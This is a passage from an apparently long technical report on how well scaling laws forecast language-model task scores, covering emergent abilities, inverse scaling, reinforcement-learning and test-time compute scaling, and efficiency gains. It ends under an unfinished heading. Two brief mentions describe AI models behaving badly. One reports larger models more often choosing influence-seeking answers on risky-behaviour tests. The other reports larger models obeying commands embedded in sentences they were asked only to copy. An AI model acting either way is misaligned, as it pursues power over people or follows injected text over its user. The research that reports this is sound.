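The argument's fourth claim is that a model that has learned more patterns is better at downstream tasks, the ones people care about. Developers have reason to test this because they want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it.

### Forecasting a test score in two steps

Forecasters usually predict a model's loss from its size and training data using a scaling law, then convert that loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They based the forecast on 16 small models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, which took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones.

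In the loss step, they predicted the loss on a test's correct answers instead of the loss on ordinary text, because this worked better for the tests they cared about most. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to it separately for each of eight multiple-choice tests. In the score step, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the room for improvement above it, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k is its steepness. An invented test with four options, with L₀ = 1 and k = 8, shows what the curve does:

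| Loss on the correct answers | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 27.9% | |
| 1.2 | 37.6% | 9.7 |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | 87.4% | 24.9 |
| 0.6 | 97.1% | 9.7 |

The same drop in loss raises accuracy more on some parts of the curve relating the two than on others. On the steep part, a small drop in loss can raise a score a lot, which partly answers Ord's scaling paradox. The curve's shape also makes forecasting harder, because scores on the flat early part give little indication of where the steep part begins.

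The forecasts for the two large models came out as follows, in percent:

| Test | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
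| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

Predictions for the first four tests came within about 2 points of the actual scores. On the two ARC tests, which consist of science questions, both steps made the predicted score too low. The loss step overestimated the loss, and the score step underestimated the score even when the researchers used the true loss. They had also left out two tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the small models' scores on them didn't rise steadily, so the results cover only tests that already looked predictable.

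The loss step can also fail because researchers haven't tuned their small models well enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They couldn't find a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning most distorts the small end of the curve, where forecasters get their data.

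### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022, performance on some tasks seemed impossible to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP scored well above it.

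Flat scores on a task can wrongly suggest that more compute won't help. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network design or the training task was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

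A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task needs a ten-token answer, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

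| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.95 per token is a moderate improvement, but it raises the score from 11% to 60%. The model in the top row gets half of all tokens right, yet on a test of 100 questions it would usually score zero. (Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, so these numbers are approximate.)

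They checked this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. Scores for the same outputs improved smoothly when they were based on the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. They also looked at the jumps that others had identified in BIG-bench and found that more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

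Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because many jumps occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an option, so errors couldn't accumulate over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice answers are also scored as all or nothing. When they rescored one model family with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, its jumps on those tasks disappeared.

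The critique shows that a model can improve gradually before its all-or-nothing score rises. That score still matters, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under an all-or-nothing score but gradually under a finer one. Forecasting depends less on the answer than on whether someone has measured the finer score in small models and knows how to convert it to the all-or-nothing score.

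### Jumps that the scoring rule does not explain

Scoring rules don't cause every jump, since the probability of the correct token doesn't always rise smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten models of each size, each started from different random values. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct number stayed near zero for much of training, then rose abruptly between two saved copies of the model. The timing varied randomly among models of the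 same size. Larger models made the jump earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes made it, but some of the smaller ones never did.

The researchers traced the jump to the model's attention to earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterward, they focused on the previous token or the place to copy from. When the researchers transferred these later attention patterns to the model from before the jump, it gained most of the missing ability. In a separate artificial task, nudging a model toward the right pattern from the start made it learn smoothly and almost at once.

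These jumps happened on single questions while small models were training, so they don't show that a whole benchmark will jump at some amount of compute. But a researcher could mistake luck for a threshold because of them. If the researcher trains one model at each size, and only the largest happens to learn the task, the chart will show a sudden new ability. With ten models at each size, the chart would show a rising chance of success. Averaging over many such skills can also produce a smooth curve, as in the toy experiment by Michaud and colleagues in the previous section.

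### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores remain difficult to forecast even when no ability appears suddenly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that much of the trouble comes from the wrong answers. An invented question with four options shows why:

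| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Correct answer's share among the four | 50% | 36% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

(The probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model could also continue with other text.) The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model does and has a lower loss, but it gets the question wrong. Predicting the score also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

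The team measured this with five model families on twelve benchmarks, calculating how strongly the models' results on each question correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only 40% of questions had a correlation that high when the result was the correct answer's share of the probability across the options. Marking answers simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

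The Brier score didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Using a smoother score, as the 2023 paper proposed, can therefore remove an apparent jump without making the result predictable. It might be better to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too. This may be possible, because the team found that they tend to change together with the probability of the correct answer as compute grows.

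### How often task scores follow a trend

Recent studies differ widely on how predictable task scores are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is among the most pessimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by researchers at Apple, is more optimistic. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares how fast different skills improve.

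| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Runs from earlier studies | 46 | 18 tests (39%) improved predictably |
| Apple's study | 130 runs, up to 17 billion parameters | 12 | Average error of 2 points, at up to 6.7 times the compute used for the fit |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 small models and 2 large ones | 8 | Average error of about 4 points, at roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small run |
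| Held and colleagues | 255 runs, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP | Exam subjects, regional English, risky behavior | Improvement at different rates |

Apple's researchers skipped the loss step and related accuracy directly to compute. With 20 training tokens per parameter, their results followed

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.30, ten times as much compute halves −log Q, which means that accuracy becomes its own square root. A score of 1% would rise to 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75% with each further tenfold increase. On a chart, this could easily look like an ability that appears suddenly, although one simple formula covers the whole curve.

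The formula is consistent with the ten-token example, where −log accuracy is ten times the loss per token. If that loss follows a power law without a floor, −log accuracy does too. Many of the tests are multiple-choice, so this can't fully explain the formula, and the Apple team doesn't offer a full explanation.

The researchers fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it predicts how a skill grows once it has appeared but not when it will appear. They also found that models trained only on C4, a collection of general web text, stayed at chance on tests of code and mathematics, so more compute doesn't reliably teach a skill if the training text contains too few examples of it. On the tests where the law did work, its average prediction error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

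The two forecasting studies differ on whether predicting loss first helps. In Apple's comparison of methods, direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, and two-step forecasts by 4.4 to 4.7. Bhagia and colleagues found that predicting loss first worked better for MMLU and HellaSwag. They were forecasting much further ahead and for models with widely varying amounts of text per parameter, so both results could be right for their own settings.

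The 39% from Lourie and colleagues is the share of tests on which accuracy follows a simple function of the loss. On the other 28 tests, results were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or improved too suddenly to extrapolate. Some of these irregularities depend more on the experiment than on the task. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one earlier study but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ showed no visible trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend began to appear with a wider range.

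The text used to measure loss matters too. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on the RedPajama collection did better than those trained on C4 at CoQA, a set of questions about passages. The order reversed when the researchers compared models with the same loss on computer code. Loss is therefore a poor way to compare models trained on different text unless it is measured on text that resembles the task.

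The format of the questions has a similar effect. In the usual version of MMLU, the model picks the letter of an answer, and Held and colleagues found that scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter together with the full text of the option, scale explained 61%, and accuracy barely fell. An S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy then also fit models from other developers, although MMLU had been one of the best-known examples of a sudden jump.

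### Skills that improve at different rates

A falling average loss can hide large differences between skills. Suppose the error on one skill falls with compute C as C^(−0.10) and the error on another as C^(−0.05). Both skills improve, but a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the second error to the first by 100^0.05, or about 1.26. Held and colleagues measured such ratios with three different collections of training text.

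Gaps between academic subjects mostly narrowed. With one collection of training text, the loss on science and mathematics questions in MMLU fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. The humanities loss went from 29% higher to 3% higher. With another collection, it was still 12% higher at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the choice of training text affects how quickly the gap narrows.

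American English's lead over other regional varieties narrowed in some cases, widened in others and hardly changed in the rest. Improvement was faster for countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of about 0.8 for all three collections, probably because the web has more text by people from those countries. On tests of risky behavior, such as seeking influence over people, models became more likely to choose some kinds of risky answer as compute grew, but not others.

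The largest of these models used less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the differences in rates may not continue at larger scales. But they show that the overall loss can fall steadily while the skills a particular user needs improve much faster or slower than average.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find examples, with a $250,000 prize pool. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, but none was strong enough for the grand prize or a second prize. The models tested used about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The organizers kept some model series private so that entrants couldn't choose tasks that exploited those models' quirks.

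The researchers suggested four causes:

| Suggested cause | Example task | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instruction | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Ending it with "fonder" |
| Imitation of human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answering no |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Choose what a beagle is not | Choosing "dog" |
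| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge whether a bet was sensible, after examples in which sensible bets won | Judging by whether the bet won |

In the beagle task, small models couldn't handle the question format and answered almost at random. Larger ones could use the format and identify a beagle as a dog, but failed to process the "not", so they did worse than random.

A high score didn't always mean that a small model had the skill. In the task about John's pet, the correct answer was "yes" every time. Most small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%, which suggests that each model tended to give the same answer to every question. The small models may therefore have answered correctly without using any logic, though the large models did get the logic wrong.

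Many of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on the last it rose throughout. The researchers tentatively suggest that medium-sized models have learned the easier, misleading task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one.

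Even when the trend reversed, the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest, so a reversal didn't mean that the model had solved the task. Better prompts helped more. A single worked example ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. When the example also showed the reasoning step by step, models of every size became almost perfect at the logic task.

GPT-4 also had mixed results on the contest tasks. According to McKenzie and colleagues, it was nearly perfect at the logic task but scored below chance, and worse than every GPT-3 model, on the altered quotations. Another task asked models to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying any commands in them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, apparently because larger models were better at following instructions and so obeyed the embedded commands.

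Inverse scaling still occurs in more recent tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion on just 7.7% of benchmark problems (115 of 1,485). The smaller models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the larger ones 41.5%, but part of that gap comes from selecting problems on which the smaller models won.

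### Average skill and particular skills

Averaging over several tests makes forecasts more accurate because some of the errors cancel. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model missed by 4.2 points on a typical test, but their average over all eight tests was only 2.8 points too low. The forecast gain in average score between the two large models was even closer, at 1.5 points compared with an actual gain of just under 1.6.

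The same comparison is much less reliable for individual tests. ARC-Easy rose by 2.6 points instead of the predicted 0.6, and OpenBookQA fell by 0.8 points instead of rising by the predicted 0.7. That fall is only four questions out of 500, so it may be due to chance. Such chance variation is one reason a single test score is harder to predict than an average.

Knowing the future loss exactly wouldn't remove these errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks by putting each model's true average loss into the standard S-shaped curve. The predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average. A small neural network cut the error to 1.99 points, using the probabilities a model gave to individual tokens and its task scores from the first fifth of training. On eight of the ten tests the study details, a version given only the early scores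 beat one also given the average loss. Averaging the loss evidently discards much of its information about a particular skill.

Loss is more useful for comparing models that already exist. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same text have the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. This applies even to abilities that nobody could have forecast, but not necessarily to models trained on different text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that later training can change task scores substantially without changing pretraining compute.

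For base models trained on similar text, lower loss is good evidence of higher average skill, and forecasts of the average can come within a few points. Forecasts of a particular skill can miss by 10 points or more, even on tests that researchers chose because they looked predictable. If small models still score no better than chance on a task, their loss on ordinary text is little help in predicting how much compute a larger model would need to learn it.

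## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on longer answers

The scaling laws in the earlier sections cover only pretraining. Developers also use compute to train the base model further with reinforcement learning, and to let the finished model write out long reasoning, or attempt a problem many times, before it gives a final answer. Both uses can make a model much better at tasks without changing the base model's loss.

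### Three models with nearly the same loss

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are the best-known example. The last two are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. In December 2026 Kaplan, of Anthropic, compared the three using pretraining losses that OpenAI had just published. To measure ability, he used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his figures:

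| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.903 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.903 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.903 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. The gap is 18 points on the public version of the index, where Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8 and o3 146.8. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on that version, so even an 18-point gap is more than a year of progress.

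The three losses are probably so close because the models share a base model or have very similar ones. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures Project guesses that OpenAI makes its reasoning models by training existing base models further, on problems that a computer can grade and on high-quality examples. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 would then come from this later training and the longer answers it makes possible, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

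GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively. The model's lower loss still seems to have helped, since it scored 10 points above GPT-4o. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. He found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

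### How reinforcement learning scales

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program marks them right or wrong. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

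Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how success grows with compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one chip. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the team held back 1,000 for testing. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

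R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are right, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. An invented case with R₀ = 0.21, A = 0.61 and B = 1 gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of M | Answers right | Gain in points |
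|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | |
| 1 | 41% | 16 |
| 10 | 57% | 16 |
| 100 | 61% | 3 |

The last tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing because the model is already close to its ceiling, A. The formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so A isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs can choose the wrong one.

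Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether they could forecast its results. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. With a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000. These forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute used to fit them, whereas OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

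The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger model also learned more efficiently, matching the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pretraining a better base model can therefore reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, and adding the two kinds of compute together hides this effect.

More recent work gives less support for forecasts outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the results with both S-shaped curves and straight lines in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In mathematics, the fits predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute they were based on. On other subjects, reliability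 depended on the test and the mix of training problems.

Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. Reinforcement learning can thus improve one skill at the expense of another. AI capabilities have grown faster since reasoning models arrived, but Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check as it has in mathematics and programming.

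### Longer answers and repeated attempts

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 drew attention to how much compute at the time of answering can help. Willison (2024) quotes the results from François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had managed 5% earlier that year. (OpenAI had trained o3 on the public examples of the puzzles.)

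With no further training, the extra compute cut o3's error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, an average of 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of compute.

A longer answer takes far less compute than pretraining, but a company spends that compute again on every question. Generating an answer takes about 2N FLOP per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning from DeepSeek V4-Pro take about 10¹⁵ FLOP. About ten billion such answers, or ten per user for a service with a billion users, would take as much compute as the model's pretraining did.

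Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the market price of using AI models of constant quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell, so the cost of a completed task stopped falling.

Repeated attempts are another way to spend compute on an answer. Cheng and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each problem in a task called BoxNet, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

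| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 51.0% |

If the base model had a 3.8% chance of solving each problem, 1,024 attempts would solve nearly all of them. The much lower result means that its chance was close to zero on about two-thirds of the problems, where more attempts would help slowly, if at all. Repeated attempts are also useful only if a person or program can pick out the right answer.

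BoxNet was a favorable case. More often, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the score on one attempt but lowered it on 1,024 attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. It averages 5.5% on one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If reinforcement learning raises the first chance to 60% and reduces the second to zero, the average on one attempt rises to 30%, but the model can't solve more than half the test, however many attempts it gets.

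This has led some researchers to suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model use methods it already had. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods a model used before and after training, in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits that suspicion. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may use some of those methods too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

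Loss curves don't measure the effects of long reasoning or repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

Toby Ord, whose scaling paradox concerned pretraining, thinks reinforcement learning uses compute even less efficiently. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he writes that pretraining compute grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and another tenfold for GPT-4.5, after which developers turned to reinforcement learning.

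He objects that a model gets very little information from each attempt. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In Khatri's experiments, an answer could run to 14,336 tokens, and a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information. Ordinary text of the same length carries about 41,000 bits for a model with a loss of 2.00.

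Ord also argues that most of the benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that answers of a fixed length improve less. If so, developers have to spend extra compute each time the model answers to get most of the gains. He expects compute to drive slower progress than it did when developers could simply scale up pretraining.

One reply is that bits aren't equally valuable. Much of the information in ordinary text is about details such as names and word choice, while a single grade on a proof is about the skill the developer wants. Early gains also took relatively little compute. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But Ord can accept this and still expect poor returns later, because a tenfold increase takes little compute only when the starting amount is small.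 OpenAI had already increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits have lasted longer than a single jump. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company then kept its faster pace. He suspects both changes mark the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. Even if he is right, the faster pace could have depended on rapidly growing compute, so it doesn't refute Ord's claim about efficiency.

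### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the main example of reinforcement learning saving compute. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. The news site Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of that, but marks the figure as speculative. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

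Epoch AI explains that most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models let developers gain at least as much from tripling the compute for later training as from tripling the compute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use these methods to match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

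In its example, an older model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training give the same performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is a rough estimate based on limited data and that it varies between benchmarks. The estimate also leaves out the cost of experiments, which had grown. If a larger model wrote some of the smaller model's training data, it isn't clear whether the count of training compute should include the larger model's compute.

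OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Large models are slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks, good tasks take time to design, and competitors were ahead in coding. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months.

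The tenfold saving was unlikely to recur every year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example becomes $200 million after eight months, and further increases are expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected the fastest growth to end within about a year, and it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

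GPT-6 has since come out, but it's unclear from the public evidence whether that forecast was right. thezvi reads OpenAI's loss curve as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then a big improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI did return to improving its base models, as Epoch AI had expected, but the curve plots loss against dates, and better methods can lower loss without more compute. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time.

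### Progress at a fixed loss

If thezvi is right about OpenAI's curve, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reinforcement learning, other training after pretraining, and longer reasoning. Much of this took a great deal of compute, which supports the general idea that more compute helps AI improve. But measuring progress by pretraining compute or by loss would have missed most of it.

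In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. He used 19 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, correcting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

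The release date captures improvement that the loss doesn't explain. For two open models with equal loss, the formula predicts that one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained as a group.

Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI measures loss on computer code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. Using data from only one developer changed the estimate more, though 52% was still within the range of error. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

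Release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better methods and data as well as more reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the 52% isn't the share of progress due to compute. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. Ivanov excluded DeepSeek V4-Pro because it was too large for his computer, and he doesn't know whether the result holds for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He is especially unsure what would happen if developers agreed to a limit on loss, since they would then have a strong reason to put more compute into everything the limit didn't cover.

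## Why the same compute buys more each year

OpenAI trained its small model gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this comparison to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

Researchers express gains from better methods and data as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since a reference date. If today's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because a developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much to get the same result.

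### How to measure an efficiency gain

To measure a gain, a researcher trains several models with each method, old and new, across a range of compute budgets, then compares how much compute each method needed to reach the same loss. If the old method took 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is fourfold.

The result can depend on which loss the researcher picks. Suppose that with the old method the loss above the floor is a × C^(−0.10). One improvement cuts the compute needed for any loss to a third. This lowers the whole curve by a constant factor, about 10%, and the gain is 3 at every scale. Another improvement changes the exponent, so that the loss falls as a × C^(−0.12). To match a new run with compute C, the old method would need C^1.2, so the gain is C^0.2 and grows with scale:

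| Compute used with the new method | Gain if the curve is 10% lower | Gain if the exponent is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 16 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 63 |

If a developer adopts the method with the steeper curve and then scales up from 1,000 to 1,000,000, its efficiency gain rises from 4 to 16 even though the method hasn't improved.

### The estimate from 2024

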